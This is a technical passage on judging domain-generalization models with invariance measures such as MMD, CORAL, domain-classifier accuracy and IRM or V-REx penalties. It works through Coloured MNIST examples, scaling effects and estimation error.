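$$\text{MMD}(P,Q) = \sup_{f \in F} \left( \mathbb{E}_{z \sim P}[f(z)] - \mathbb{E}_{z' \sim Q}[f(z')] \right).$$

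If F contains every bounded continuous function, the MMD is zero only when P and Q are identical, but this set is too rich to work with on finite samples. Gretton and colleagues therefore use a smaller set of smooth functions, which they generate from a *kernel*. A kernel k(z, z′) is a similarity score for two points. The Gaussian kernel, $\exp(-\gamma\|z-z'\|^2)$, equals 1 for identical points and falls towards 0 as they move apart. With this choice there is no need to search for the best function, because the squared MMD has a closed form:

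$$\text{MMD}^2(P,Q) = \mathbb{E}[k(z,\tilde z)] + \mathbb{E}[k(z',\tilde z')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(z,z')].$$

Here z and z̃ are independent draws from P, while z′ and z̃′ are independent draws from Q. The formula adds the average similarity within each environment and subtracts twice the average similarity between them. With m examples from one environment and n from the other, the unbiased estimate is

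$$\frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i \neq j} k(z_i,z_j) + \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i \neq j} k(z'_i,z'_j) - \frac{2}{mn}\sum_{i,j} k(z_i,z'_j).$$

This estimate leaves out each example's similarity to itself. It can be negative, which only means that the samples look slightly more alike than two samples from one distribution usually do. A common alternative keeps the self-similarities and divides by m² and n². It is never negative, but it is too high on average. For example, if a feature is +1 or -1 with equal probability in both environments, the true MMD is zero, but with 50 examples from each environment and γ = 1, the biased estimate of the squared MMD averages about 0.02. The bias shrinks as the samples grow, so biased estimates from samples of different sizes are not comparable.

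With a Gaussian kernel, the true MMD is zero only if the two distributions are the same, but Gretton and colleagues point out that a polynomial kernel of degree two cannot distinguish distributions with the same mean and variance. The value of the MMD also depends on the scale of the features and the width of the kernel, which is set by γ. *An Empirical Investigation of Domain Generalization with Empirical Risk Minimizers* adds up Gaussian kernels with γ from 0.001 to 1,000 instead of using a single width.

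### CORAL's means and covariances

CORAL, short for correlation alignment, is a cheaper comparison that uses no kernel. In its original form, from *Deep CORAL* (2016), it is the squared difference between the covariance matrices of d features in two domains:

$$\frac{1}{4d^2}\|C_1 - C_2\|_F^2,$$

where the norm adds up the squares of all the entries. This ignores the means. If a brighter camera adds 5 to a feature in one environment and changes nothing else, the value is zero. The version of CORAL that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz put into DomainBed matches the means as well. As a measure for finished models, *An Empirical Investigation of Domain Generalization with Empirical Risk Minimizers* uses

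$$\|\mu_1-\mu_2\|^2 + \|C_1-C_2\|_F^2,$$

which would be 25 in the camera example. It is zero in the same cases as the MMD with the degree-two kernel $(z \cdot z' + 1)^2$, so it has the same limitation. Suppose a feature follows a standard normal distribution in one environment and is always +1 or -1, equally often, in the other. Its mean is 0 and its variance 1 in both, so the mean-and-covariance discrepancy is zero, but a single value of the feature is enough to tell the environments apart.

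### A classifier as a two-sample test

A domain classifier addresses the same question by predicting which domain each example came from. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, describe the procedure for two samples of equal size. A developer labels the examples from one sample 0 and those from the other 1, shuffles them, and splits them into two parts. The developer then trains a classifier on one part and measures its accuracy on the other. If the samples come from the same distribution, accuracy should be near 50%, so the last step is to check whether it exceeds 50% by more than chance would explain. To compare candidate models, the developer trains a new classifier on each model's representation.

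If the two distributions are identical, the classifier's accuracy on n held-out examples has a standard deviation of $1/(2\sqrt{n})$, which is 5 percentage points for 100 examples and 1.6 points for 1,000. Detecting a small difference therefore takes many examples. If the classifier's true accuracy is 55%, Lopez-Paz and Oquab's formula gives a 26% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level with 100 held-out examples, and a 94% chance with 1,000.

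The accuracy corresponds to a theoretical distance called the *H-divergence*, which Shai Ben-David and colleagues use to bound a model's error in a new domain. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, write it as follows, where H is a family of classifiers that output 0 or 1:

$$d_H(P,Q) = \sup_{h \in H} \left| P(h=1) - Q(h=1) \right|.$$

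If h = 1 means "from the first environment", the accuracy of h on equal-sized samples is $\frac12 + \frac12\left(P(h=1) - Q(h=1)\right)$. So the best accuracy in H is $\frac12 + \frac12 d_H$, provided H also contains the opposite of each of its classifiers. An accuracy of 50% corresponds to a distance of 0, and 100% to 1. MMD has the same form as $d_H$, but with smooth functions in place of yes-or-no classifiers.

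### Capacity, training and chance level

The distance depends on which classifiers the family H contains, and Zhao and colleagues give the two extremes. The distance is always zero if H contains only the two constant classifiers. If H contains every possible classifier, the distance is the *total variation*, which is the largest difference between any event's probability under P and its probability under Q. Total variation is zero only if P and Q are identical.

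Practical classifiers fall in between, and their accuracy depends on the training method as well as the classifier family. Suppose a feature is always 0 in one environment and is +1 or -1, equally often, in the other. Logistic regression gets only 50% accuracy, because the feature has the same mean in both environments, which makes the best weight zero. A single well-placed threshold, which is also a linear classifier, reaches 75%, and a small neural network can reach 100%. Low accuracy therefore shows only that one kind of classifier, trained in one way, could not distinguish the environments well.

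Lopez-Paz and Oquab note that a more flexible classifier misses fewer patterns but needs more training data, which leaves fewer examples for measuring its accuracy. In their experiments, extra flexibility brought no significant improvement. A flexible classifier can also memorize which environment each training example came from and reach 100% accuracy on the training data even if the environments are identical, so the accuracy should come from held-out examples. The classifier inside DANN is a poor gauge because it trains against a representation that keeps changing to lower its accuracy, so it may score badly only because it hasn't yet adapted to the latest changes. Freezing the representation and training a new classifier on it avoids this problem.

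Chance accuracy is 50% only for two environments of equal size. With three equal environments, it is 33%. If the environments contain 8,000, 1,000 and 1,000 examples, a classifier that has learned nothing can be right 80% of the time by always predicting the largest environment. *An Empirical Investigation of Domain Generalization with Empirical Risk Minimizers* discards surplus examples at random to make the samples equal in size. In *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2021) instead average the accuracy over environments and subtract 1/K for K environments, so that zero always means chance.

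Galstyan and colleagues also restrict the domain classifier to the same family as the model's head, which is linear in their experiments, to ignore information about the environment that the head could not decode. The H-divergence makes this reasoning more precise. If no classifier in H gets above 55% accuracy, the distance is at most 0.10, so no head from H can predict a given class more than 10 percentage points more often in one environment than in the other. This bound depends on the accuracy of the best classifier in the family, and training may find a worse one. In the example with the feature at 0 or ±1, logistic regression detects no difference between the environments, but a linear head with a threshold at 0.5 would predict the positive class for none of the examples in one environment and half of those in the other.

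### Why colour goes undetected

The most serious limitation is that a representation can have the same distribution in every training environment and still predict badly in a new one, whichever kernel or classifier is used. This happens in Coloured MNIST if the two classes are exactly balanced. In the environment where colour agrees with the label 90% of the time, 90% of one class and 10% of the other are red, so half of all the images are red. Where colour agrees 80% of the time, the proportions are 80% and 20%, so half are red again. A representation that contains only colour therefore has the same distribution in both environments. Its MMD is zero for every kernel, its CORAL discrepancy is zero, and no domain classifier can exceed 50% accuracy, but a model that uses it is only 10% accurate on the unseen domain.

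Unlabelled images from the unseen domain would not expose the problem either, because half of them are red too.

These comparisons use the *marginal* distribution, that is, the distribution of features over all examples regardless of class. A *class-conditional* comparison looks at one class at a time. Within a class, colour takes its usual value for 90% of the examples in one environment and 80% in the other. The best domain classifier guesses the 90% environment when it sees the usual colour and the 80% environment otherwise. It is right for 90% of the examples from the former and 20% of those from the latter, which averages 55%. The same calculation for other representations gives:

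| Representation | Best domain classifier, all examples | Best domain classifier, within a class | Accuracy in training environments | Accuracy in unseen domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Shape only | 50% | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| Colour only | 50% | 55% | 85% | 10% |
| Shape and colour | 52.5% | 55% | 85% | 10% |

The marginal comparison detects a difference between the two environments when the representation contains both shape and colour, because the two cues agree on 70% of the images in one environment and 65% in the other. It scores a representation of shape alone the same as one of colour alone, and a developer who used source validation to break that tie would choose colour.

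Zhao and colleagues construct a more extreme case with one input and no label noise. In the source domain, x is uniform between -1 and 0, and the upper half of that interval is the positive class. In the target domain, x is uniform between 1 and 2, and the lower half is positive. A representation that adds 1 to the source inputs and subtracts 1 from the target inputs gives both domains the same uniform distribution between 0 and 1, but with the classes swapped. Any prediction a head makes at a given point is therefore wrong in exactly one domain, so the head's error rates in the two domains add up to 100%. If both were training domains, we could detect this through source validation, because every head would average 50% error, but we can't detect it from the training data if one of them is the unseen domain.

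### Comparing environments within each class

Both measures have class-conditional versions. The version for MMD or CORAL averages the discrepancies computed separately for each class. For domain classifiers, Galstyan and colleagues train a separate classifier for each class and average the accuracies. They include the unseen domains for analysis, but the same calculation works with training environments alone. Class-conditional measures require labels, which a developer has for every training environment. In domain adaptation, the target data usually have no labels, which helps explain why so many methods from that field match only the marginal distribution.

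Comparing domains within each class leaves fewer examples per comparison, which makes the estimates less reliable. With γ = 1, the squared MMD between the two colour distributions within a class is about 0.02, which is as large as the average bias from comparing two samples of 50 examples from the same distribution. On OfficeHome, which has 65 classes, each comparison uses on average only one sixty-fifth of the data.

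If the class proportions are the same in every environment, matching the feature distributions within each class also matches them overall. The converse is false in general, as the colour example shows, but Galstyan and colleagues prove that it holds when a single head classifies every environment perfectly. Each class then has its own region of the feature space, so any mismatch within a class also appears in the overall distribution. The within-class and overall versions should therefore give similar results when candidates classify the training environments almost perfectly and the class proportions are the same across environments, at least with a flexible enough domain classifier. They can differ considerably when the labels are noisy or the classes are hard to separate.

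### Environment information that the head never uses

A high value can be just as misleading. Suppose a representation has one entry for the shape of the digit and another for a tag, such as a camera's colour cast, that is +1 in one environment and -1 in the other. The head gives the tag a weight of zero, so the model makes the same predictions as a shape-only model in every environment. But a domain classifier that uses the tag is 100% accurate. The squared MMD with γ = 1 is about 1.0, roughly fifty times the value for colour within a class, and the mean-and-covariance discrepancy is 4. (The original CORAL value is zero because the tag doesn't vary within an environment.) Deleting the tag would lower domain-classifier accuracy to 50% without changing any predictions.

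Class-conditional versions don't help here, because the tag separates the environments equally well within each class. Restricting the domain classifier to linear functions doesn't help either, because a linear function could use the tag even though this model's head doesn't. A developer could instead compare the distributions of the model's logits, which the tag doesn't affect, but a colour-only model would still pass the marginal test.

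The example depends on the weight being exactly zero. If the head gave the tag a weight of 0.1, the tag would move the logit by only 0.1 in either training environment, but an unseen domain with a tag value of 30 would move it by 3, enough to reverse many predictions. Domain-classifier accuracy is 100% whether the weight is 0 or 0.1, so it doesn't show whether the tag is harmless. Galstyan and colleagues conclude that a model can generalize without making its training environments indistinguishable. They obtained good accuracy on an unseen hospital using fixed features that still separated the domains well.

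### When class proportions differ

Suppose that 10% of patients at one hospital have a disease and 50% at another, and that a model diagnoses all of them correctly. A domain classifier could use these diagnoses alone, guessing the second hospital for every positive and the first for every negative. It would be right for 90% of the first hospital's patients and 50% of the second's, or 70% on average. Any representation that supports perfect diagnosis must allow at least this accuracy. A constant representation is useless for diagnosis but allows only 50%, so choosing the model with the lowest domain-classifier accuracy would favor it over the perfect model.

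Zhao and colleagues turn this conflict into a lower bound on error. They measure the difference between two distributions by the Jensen-Shannon distance $d_{JS}$, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap. Write $Y_1, Y_2$ for the label distributions of two domains, $Z_1, Z_2$ for their feature distributions, and $\varepsilon_1, \varepsilon_2$ for the error rates of a head that both share. If the labels differ at least as much as the features do, then

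$$\varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2 \ge \frac{1}{2}\left(d_{JS}(Y_1,Y_2) - d_{JS}(Z_1,Z_2)\right)^2.$$

The proof uses the fact that a head cannot create differences that are absent from the features, so its predictions differ between the domains by no more than the features do. If the true labels differ by more than that, the predictions must differ from the labels in at least one domain. This mismatch implies a minimum error rate, because $d_{JS}$ between labels and predictions is at most the square root of the error rate.

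For class shares of 10% and 50%, the label distance is 0.383, so with perfectly aligned features the bound on the sum of the two error rates is 7.3%. The true minimum is at least 40%. With aligned features, the head must diagnose the disease equally often at both hospitals, say in a fraction r of patients. It is then wrong for at least |r - 0.1| of the patients at one hospital and |r - 0.5| at the other, and these add up to at least 40%. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their bound could be tighter. In their example with swapped classes, the bound is zero because the class proportions are equal, but the actual errors add up to 100%.

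*Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) concludes from the bound that methods that align features while minimizing source error are "fundamentally flawed" when label distributions differ. The problem is easier to handle in model selection, because the developer knows the class proportions of every training environment. The developer can sample each class equally often in each environment before computing the discrepancy, or compare environments within each class. Galstyan and colleagues describe the shift in class proportions in Terra Incognita as serious. Without such a correction, values on a benchmark like this will partly reflect which animals live near which camera.

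Matching features within each class can have a similar problem. Arjovsky and colleagues note that this approach could in principle solve Coloured MNIST as well as IRM does, but that it fails if the distribution of digits changes between environments. For instance, suppose there is no label noise and the digit 1 makes up half of the class 0 to 4 in one environment and a fifth of it in the other, with the remaining digits equally common. Within that class, a domain classifier can reach 65% accuracy from a representation that preserves the identity of each digit, but only 55% from colour. The criterion therefore favours colour, even though the correct label for each digit never changes. *Domain Generalization using Causal Matching* (2020) instead compares representations of the same object across domains. This avoids the problem, but the developer has to know, or infer, which images show the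 same object.

### Over-matching

A model can also achieve a low discrepancy by discarding information that predicts the label, which is one meaning of *over-matching*. In the limiting case, the representation is constant. *Robust Domain Adaptation* (2020) describes the trade-off for two domains. The discrepancy is a maximum over classifiers used to distinguish the domains, while the lowest error that one head can achieve on both domains is a minimum over heads. Removing information from the representation leaves fewer classifiers and heads to choose from, so the discrepancy cannot increase and the lowest achievable error cannot decrease.

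Source validation catches the worst cases, but milder ones are harder to judge. Suppose one feature agrees with the label 80% of the time in every domain, while another agrees 95% and 90% of the time in the two training environments and 92% in the unseen domain. With balanced classes, the best within-class domain classifier scores 50% on the first feature and 52.5% on the second. Choosing the lowest score therefore selects the first feature and loses 12 points of accuracy on the unseen domain. On Coloured MNIST, however, preferring the steadier feature is correct. A developer can't tell these two situations apart from the training data, because colour's agreement rates in Coloured MNIST's training environments differ only in degree from 95% and 90%.

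Shui, Wang and Gagné (2021), in *On the benefits of representation regularization in invariance based domain generalization*, use "over-matching" for a different problem, in which the representation keeps the label information but aligns the training environments in a needlessly complicated way. In their example, the representation folds one environment's inputs onto the other's, so the features match within each class, and the error is zero in both training environments. But if an unseen domain's inputs within each class differ from those of one training environment by a total variation of ε, the model's error there can be ε. Many other representations match the training environments equally well, and some are more robust to such a shift. Discrepancy can't be used to choose among these representations because it is zero for all of them, so Shui and colleagues add a separate penalty on how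 sharply the representation changes with its input.

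## How rescaling a model changes these values

Multiplying all of a classifier's logits by the same positive number changes its confidence but never the class it predicts, yet it can change the invariance penalty by a factor of hundreds. Similarly, if a network's features become ten times larger and the head's weights ten times smaller, every prediction and its confidence stay the same, but the MMD and CORAL values change. Candidate models usually differ in the scale of both their logits and their features, because the learning rate, regularization, architecture and length of training all affect it.

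### Confidence and the invariance penalty

For a model that uses one feature of Coloured MNIST, the IRMv1 penalty is the square of a(sigmoid(a) - p), where a is the size of the logit and p is how often the feature agrees with the label. The logit size affects the penalty both through the model's confidence, sigmoid(a), and as a multiplier. A shape-only model with a = 3 is 95% confident but right only 75% of the time, so its penalty in each environment is (3 × 0.203)² ≈ 0.37, about fifty times that of the colour-only model at its best logit. A colour-only model with a = 0.1 is badly underconfident, but the small multiplier reduces its average penalty to 0.0011.

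The table adds a third kind of model, which outputs +3 or -3 at random. It also gives the V-REx penalty and the IRMv1 penalty after temperature scaling, a correction explained below.

| Model | IRMv1 penalty | IRMv1 after temperature scaling | V-REx penalty | Accuracy in unseen domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape only, a = 1.10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 75% |
| Shape only, a = 3 | 0.37 | 0 | 0 | 75% |
| Colour only, a = 0.1 | 0.0011 | 0.0075 | 0.000025 | 10% |
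| Colour only, a = 1.73 | 0.0075 | 0.0075 | 0.0075 | 10% |
| Colour only, a = 3 | 0.12 | 0.0075 | 0.0225 | 10% |
| Random, a = 3 | 1.84 | 0 | 0 | 50% |

Choosing the model with the lowest raw IRMv1 penalty would favour any of the three colour models over the overconfident shape model. V-REx avoids this mistake because the shape model's loss is the same in both environments, however confident the model is. But the colour model's two losses differ by 0.1a, so its V-REx penalty is 0.0025a². Shrinking the logits can therefore make this penalty arbitrarily small.

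The overconfident shape model satisfies the condition that IRM was designed to test, because each output corresponds to the same label frequencies in both environments. *Towards Understanding Variants of Invariant Risk Minimization through the Lens of Calibration* (Yoshida and Naganuma, 2024) makes the same point with a model that is overconfident by 10 percentage points everywhere and still counts as invariant. The IRMv1 penalty is stricter because it also requires the confidence to be right on average.

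Algorithms with similar accuracy can differ widely in calibration. Yoshida and Naganuma compared ERM with five approximations of IRM on three image datasets, stopping training early to keep accuracy in the test domain comparable. Average accuracy ranged from 75.0% to 78.1%, while the variance of calibration error across environments ranged from 9.2 to 31.1.

### Temperature scaling

*Temperature scaling* divides all of a model's logits by one number, the temperature, chosen to minimize cross-entropy on held-out data. To compare penalties, a developer would fit one temperature per candidate model on data pooled from the training environments, weighting each environment equally. The overconfident shape model gets a temperature of 2.73, which returns its logit to 1.10. The colour model with a = 0.1 gets a temperature of 0.058, which raises its logit to 1.73.

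This works because the temperature and the multiplier in IRMv1 both rescale the logits. At the best pooled temperature, the derivatives in the training environments average to zero, so any remaining penalty comes from disagreement between environments. Fitting a separate temperature in each environment would remove that penalty too, giving the colour model a logit of 2.20 in one environment and 1.39 in the other.

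Temperature scaling makes the problem of uninformative models worse. The random model in the table has a raw penalty of 1.84, which would normally rule it out. But its best temperature is infinite, so scaling turns it into the constant model, whose penalty is zero at any temperature. A selection rule that uses scaled penalties therefore needs a separate requirement on accuracy or loss.

Scaled penalties also depend on how informative a feature is. Suppose three features each become ten percentage points less reliable from one training environment to the next:

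| Agreement with the label | Best pooled logit | Penalty after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|
| 60%, then 50% | 0.20 | 0.0001 |
| 90%, then 80% | 1.73 | 0.0075 |
| 99%, then 89% | 2.75 | 0.019 |

The change in reliability is the same in each row, but the penalty is almost 200 times higher for the most informative feature than for the least informative one. A lower scaled penalty can therefore mean that a model has learned less, even if its accuracy is above chance.

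One way to remove the multiplier is to compare calibration errors directly. Yoshida and Naganuma measure invariance by the variance of the expected calibration error across environments. This error groups examples by confidence and averages the absolute gap between confidence and accuracy. Their derivation assumes that the model is overconfident in every environment, because recent networks usually are. Temperature scaling on pooled data breaks this assumption. The scaled colour model is 85% confident, and its accuracy is 90% in one training environment and 80% in the other. Its calibration error is therefore five percentage points in both, and the variance is zero. The signed gaps would differ, since the model is underconfident in the first environment and overconfident in the second.

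### Feature size and maximum mean discrepancy

Multiplying a model's features by a constant and dividing the head's weights by the same constant leaves its predictions unchanged. The IRM penalty also stays the same, because Arjovsky et al. compute it from the model's output, using a dummy classifier fixed at 1. MMD and CORAL can change, because they are computed from the features alone.

Suppose a model has one feature, which follows a normal distribution with variance 1 and mean 0 in one environment and mean 1 in the other. For a Gaussian kernel of width 1, which corresponds to γ = 0.5 in the earlier notation, multiplying the feature by c gives

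$$\text{MMD}^2(c) = \frac{2}{\sqrt{1+2c^2}}\left(1-\exp\left(-\frac{c^2}{2(1+2c^2)}\right)\right).$$

At c = 1 the MMD is 0.177, close to its maximum. If the feature is much smaller, the kernel treats nearly all pairs of examples as identical. If it is much larger, the kernel treats most pairs as unrelated, even within an environment. The MMD falls towards zero in both cases, although the two distributions overlap exactly as much as before. The best domain classifier's accuracy remains 69%, because rescaling only moves its threshold.

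| Feature multiplied by | Squared MMD, width 1 | Squared MMD, median width | Squared MMD, sum of seven kernels | Mean-and-covariance discrepancy | Best domain classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0097 | 0.175 | 0.37 | 0.01 | 69% |
| 1 | 0.177 | 0.175 | 0.40 | 1 | 69% |
| 10 | 0.031 | 0.175 | 0.38 | 100 | 69% |
| 100 | 0.0031 | 0.175 | 0.10 | 10,000 | 69% |

A training algorithm can rescale a model's features without aligning the environments any better. Zhu (2022) visualizes "space collapse" in the features of networks trained with DANN or a class-aware variant. If the collapse shrinks the features overall, that alone can lower an MMD with a fixed kernel width.

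Raw values are also unreliable for comparing training steps, because features can grow or shrink during a run. *A principled approach to model validation in domain generalization* compares checkpoints recorded every 100 or 300 steps, using a score that gives the validation loss a weight of 0.8 and MMD a weight of 0.2. The score also includes a factor for putting the two terms on the same scale, which the paper sets to 1 because the terms were of similar size when training was stable. A single factor cannot correct for features that change size between checkpoints. With those weights and the kernel of width 1, enlarging the features tenfold would lower the score by 0.029, as much as lowering the validation loss by 0.037.

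### Means, covariances and the number of features

In CORAL, multiplying a model's features by c multiplies the squared difference in means by c² and the squared difference in covariances by c⁴. Rescaling therefore changes the balance between the two terms. Suppose one model's feature differs between environments only in its mean, by 1, and another's only in its variance, by 0.5. Their discrepancies are 1 and 0.25. If both features become ten times larger, the discrepancies become 100 and 2,500, so the second model now has the larger discrepancy even though both were rescaled by the same factor.

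The discrepancy also depends on the number of features. The definition given earlier adds up the squared differences, but the code in *experiments.algorithms.deepCORAL*, adapted from DomainBed, averages them over the features for the means and over all pairs of features for the covariances. If every feature's mean shifts by 0.1, the summed version gives 5.1 for a network with 512 features and 20.5 for one with 2,048, and the averaged version gives 0.01 for both. If only ten features shift by 0.1, the summed version gives 0.1 for both networks, but the averaged version is four times lower for the larger one, so neither version makes different architectures comparable in general.

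These values have no upper limit, whereas the squared MMD with a single Gaussian kernel cannot exceed 2. The lack of a limit is a problem for any selection rule that adds such a discrepancy to the loss, because a candidate with large features can have a discrepancy many times larger than any difference in loss between candidates.

### Adjusting the kernel or the features

The *median rule* sets the kernel width to the median distance between examples, so the width grows in proportion to the features. In the table, this rule gives 0.175 at every scale. The developer has to recompute the width for each candidate model, because reusing one network's width for the others would make the values depend on scale again.

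Software packages set the kernel width differently, so two packages can report different MMD values for the same features. PyTorch's *maximum mean discrepancy* uses a width of 1 by default, as in the example. emundo's *Source code for ecgan.evaluation.metrics.mmd* can apply the median rule to distances between the two samples. By default, dalib bases the width on a running estimate of the average distance during training. pygda's *MMD* combines five kernels whose widths it computes from the data.

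The median rule corrects for the overall scale but not for the relative scale of different features. Suppose we add an independent noise feature to the representation, with a standard deviation of 10 in both environments. The median distance rises to almost 10, and the squared MMD falls from 0.175 to about 0.006. The best domain classifier still reaches 69% accuracy by ignoring the noise, and the head can ignore it too.

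*An Empirical Investigation of Domain Generalization with Empirical Risk Minimizers* adds up kernels of many widths, which avoids having to choose one. With one kernel for each power of ten from γ = 0.001 to γ = 1,000, the total in the example stays between 0.37 and 0.40 as the feature grows from a tenth of its original size to ten times that size. The total falls to 0.10 at a hundred times the original size, because most of the kernels are then too narrow.

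The range of kernel widths is much less adequate for a real network, because distances between examples grow with the number of features. For 512 independent normal features with variance 1, the expected similarity of two examples from the same environment is $(1+4\gamma)^{-256}$. This is 0.36 for γ = 0.001 but only 0.00004 for γ = 0.01, so nearly all of the similarity comes from the widest kernel. If the features become ten times larger, even the widest kernel gives a similarity of about $10^{-37}$, and the true MMD is practically zero however much the environments differ. Correlations between features make this less extreme, but a developer should check that the widths suit the distances in each candidate model.

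Another approach is to divide each feature by its standard deviation in the pooled data. This would fix the example with the noisy feature. However, it also enlarges tiny features that the head barely uses, so a difference between environments in one of those counts as much as a difference in an important feature.

The result of standardization also depends on how the network arranges information among its features. Arjovsky points out that any invertible transformation of the features leaves the predictions unchanged if the head reverses it. For example, a network could replace two features with their sum and difference. *Whitening* accounts for all such linear transformations by transforming the features so that they are uncorrelated and each has variance 1. The result is unique up to a rotation, which changes neither a Gaussian MMD nor the mean-and-covariance discrepancy. But whitening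 2,048 features requires estimating about two million variances and covariances, and it magnifies combinations of features that vary little, including noise.

Domain-classifier accuracy needs less correction for rescaling. The best accuracy a linear classifier can achieve is the same after any invertible linear transformation of the features. The accuracy of a trained classifier can still change, because a penalty on large weights or a fixed number of training steps makes features with small values harder to use. Standardizing the features and using the same training procedure for every candidate reduces this effect.

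### Shuffling examples between environments

A developer can also estimate what value the same model would have if the environments did not differ. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization Analysis via Influence Function*, Ye, Xie and colleagues (2021) pool the training examples, randomly divide them into the same number of artificial environments, and recompute their measure without retraining the model. They compare the original value with this one because they have no common standard for what counts as small.

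Their own measure estimates how the head would change if training gave slightly more weight to one environment, then takes the logarithm of the variance of that change across environments. They tested it on VLCS, a benchmark made from four photograph collections, with one collection (SUN09) held out. The algorithms included ERM, Mixup (which trains on blends of examples) and group DRO (which gives more weight to environments with a high loss):

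| Algorithm | Average value of the measure | Compared with shuffled value | Accuracy on the worst collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 1.85 | nearly the same | 62.8% |
| Mixup | 2.58 | nearly the same | 63.9% |
| Group DRO | 5.09 | clearly higher | 60.2% |

SUN09 was the worst collection, since all three algorithms averaged over 70% on each of the others. Ranking by raw values would put ERM above Mixup, although Mixup was slightly more accurate. The two are equal in the shuffled comparison, which flags only group DRO. This evidence is encouraging but weak, because it covers only three algorithms and accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.2 to 2.6 points between runs.

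Ye and colleagues did not apply the shuffled comparison to the invariance penalty, but its effect on Coloured MNIST is easy to work out. The overconfident shape model has a penalty of 0.37 before and after shuffling, so the difference is zero, as it should be. For a colour-only model, the difference is 0.0025a², which is the V-REx penalty in this example. Subtracting the shuffled value removes the effect of miscalibration that the environments share, but temperature scaling is still necessary because a colour model can lower its score by shrinking its logits.

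For MMD, the true value after shuffling is zero at any scale, so subtracting it does not help. The spread of MMD estimates over many shuffles is more useful because it measures how much MMD varies by chance for those features. With 100 examples per environment and a kernel of width 1, the squared MMD in the one-feature example is about 28 standard deviations above zero when the feature is multiplied by 0.1, 22 at its original size and 5.5 when multiplied by 10. The first two are now close, but the third is still much lower because the kernel is too narrow to detect the difference well.

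Such a score measures how detectable a difference is, so it grows with sample size. With 200 examples per environment, all three scores would roughly double. Candidate models therefore need to be compared on samples of the same size. Turning the scores into p-values would discard most of the information. Seldon's MMD detector uses 100 shuffles by default, and differences of 22 and 28 standard deviations would both exceed all 100 shuffled values, so the two models would get the same p-value.

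When class proportions differ between environments, shuffling examples only within each class keeps that difference from affecting the comparison.

### Comparing models from one configuration

Raw values are safest to compare when the models differ only in their random seed, with the same architecture, algorithm, hyperparameters and number of training steps, and are evaluated with the same held-out examples, kernel and domain-classifier settings. Systematic differences in scale are then small, although two seeds can still produce different levels of confidence or features of different magnitudes.

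The IRMv1 penalty can vary widely by chance between training runs with the same settings. Ye and colleagues trained ERM 12 times on VLCS with default settings. With VOC2007 held out, the penalty averaged 0.00016 with a standard deviation of 0.00020. Some of this variation may be estimation error, because their estimates could be negative, but the true penalty cannot be.

*An Empirical Investigation of Domain Generalization with Empirical Risk Minimizers* measured the estimation error of domain-classifier accuracy for ten models on VLCS. Recomputing the accuracy on random samples of 80% of the data gave a standard deviation of about 4% of the mean, or 3.5 percentage points for an accuracy of 80%. A difference between two seeds that is smaller than this could easily be noise.

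## The argument from similar training environments to a new domain

An invariance penalty, MMD or domain-classifier accuracy describes only the environments that a developer already has. To treat a low value as a reason to expect good predictions elsewhere, the developer needs an argument with three premises:

1. A low measured value means that the model is invariant across the training environments.
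2. What is invariant across the training environments stays invariant in the unseen domain.
3. An invariant model with low training error has low error in the unseen domain.

Under the penalty, features are "invariant" if the best prediction from them is the same in every environment, while under MMD and domain classifiers, they are invariant if their distribution is the same. The developer can test the first premise on held-out data, but the other two concern a domain from which the developer has no data.

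### Measuring invariance with limited data

The best support for trusting a low penalty is a theorem by Ahuja and colleagues. Suppose a developer fixes a set of |H| candidates before looking at the held-out data and accepts those with a penalty below a tolerance ε. Let κ be the smallest gap between any candidate's true penalty and ε, and let L′ be the largest derivative that a single example can produce. If the number of held-out examples exceeds

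$$\frac{16L'^4}{\kappa^2}\log\frac{2|H|}{\delta},$$

then with probability at least 1 - δ, the developer accepts exactly the candidates whose true penalty is below ε. The number of candidates matters little, because going from 10 to 1,000 less than doubles the requirement at δ = 0.05. The gap κ matters a great deal. For the shape-only and colour-only models of Coloured MNIST, with the tolerance halfway between their penalties of 0 and 0.0075, the formula requires about 23 million examples.

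In practice far fewer are enough, because the theorem relies on a worst-case inequality and a wasteful estimate. Ahuja and colleagues divide the examples from each environment into pairs, multiply the two derivatives in each pair, and average the products. Like Arjovsky's product of two separate samples, this is correct on average but noisy. With 1,000 examples from an environment, the estimate for the shape-only model has a standard error of 0.010, which is more than the colour model's entire penalty. Averaging over all possible pairs of the same 1,000 examples cuts the standard error to 0.0003. That average has a simple form:

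$$\bar g^2 - \frac{s^2}{n},$$

where $\bar g$ is the mean derivative, s² is the variance of the derivatives and n is the number of examples.

An estimated penalty can be negative even though the true penalty is a square, because the formula's second term subtracts the average amount that sampling error adds to $\bar g^2$. When the sampling error happens to be small, this subtracts too much. In large samples, a model with a true penalty of exactly zero gets a negative estimate about 68% of the time. A negative estimate therefore doesn't mean that a model is more invariant than one with an estimate of zero. If a developer picks the model with the lowest estimate, the choice among several invariant models is a matter of luck, and models with more variable derivatives can get estimates further below zero.

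Small batches make this much worse. Suppose a developer takes 64 examples from one environment, splits them in half and multiplies the mean derivatives of the two halves. For the colour-only model, the result is negative in about a third of batches in either environment. Squaring each batch's derivative avoids negative values but brings back the upward bias of small samples, and averaging over more batches doesn't remove it. A better estimate averages the derivative over all held-out examples from an environment, then squares the average and subtracts s²/n.

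With few environments, the value is also imprecise as an estimate for environments in general. If the losses of all possible environments followed a normal distribution, the standard deviation of an estimated V-REx penalty would be 141% of the true value with two environments and 100% with three. More examples from the same environments wouldn't reduce this error.

Ahuja and colleagues also measured how much data IRM needs as a training method. These are their average error rates in the unseen domain of the original Coloured MNIST, where guessing gives 50% and the shape-only model 25%:

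| Training examples | ERM | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 78.0% | 77.1% |
| 5,000 | 75.2% | 74.9% |
| 10,000 | 74.7% | 60.4% |
| 30,000 | 69.9% | 49.6% |
| 60,000 | 72.0% | 32.8% |

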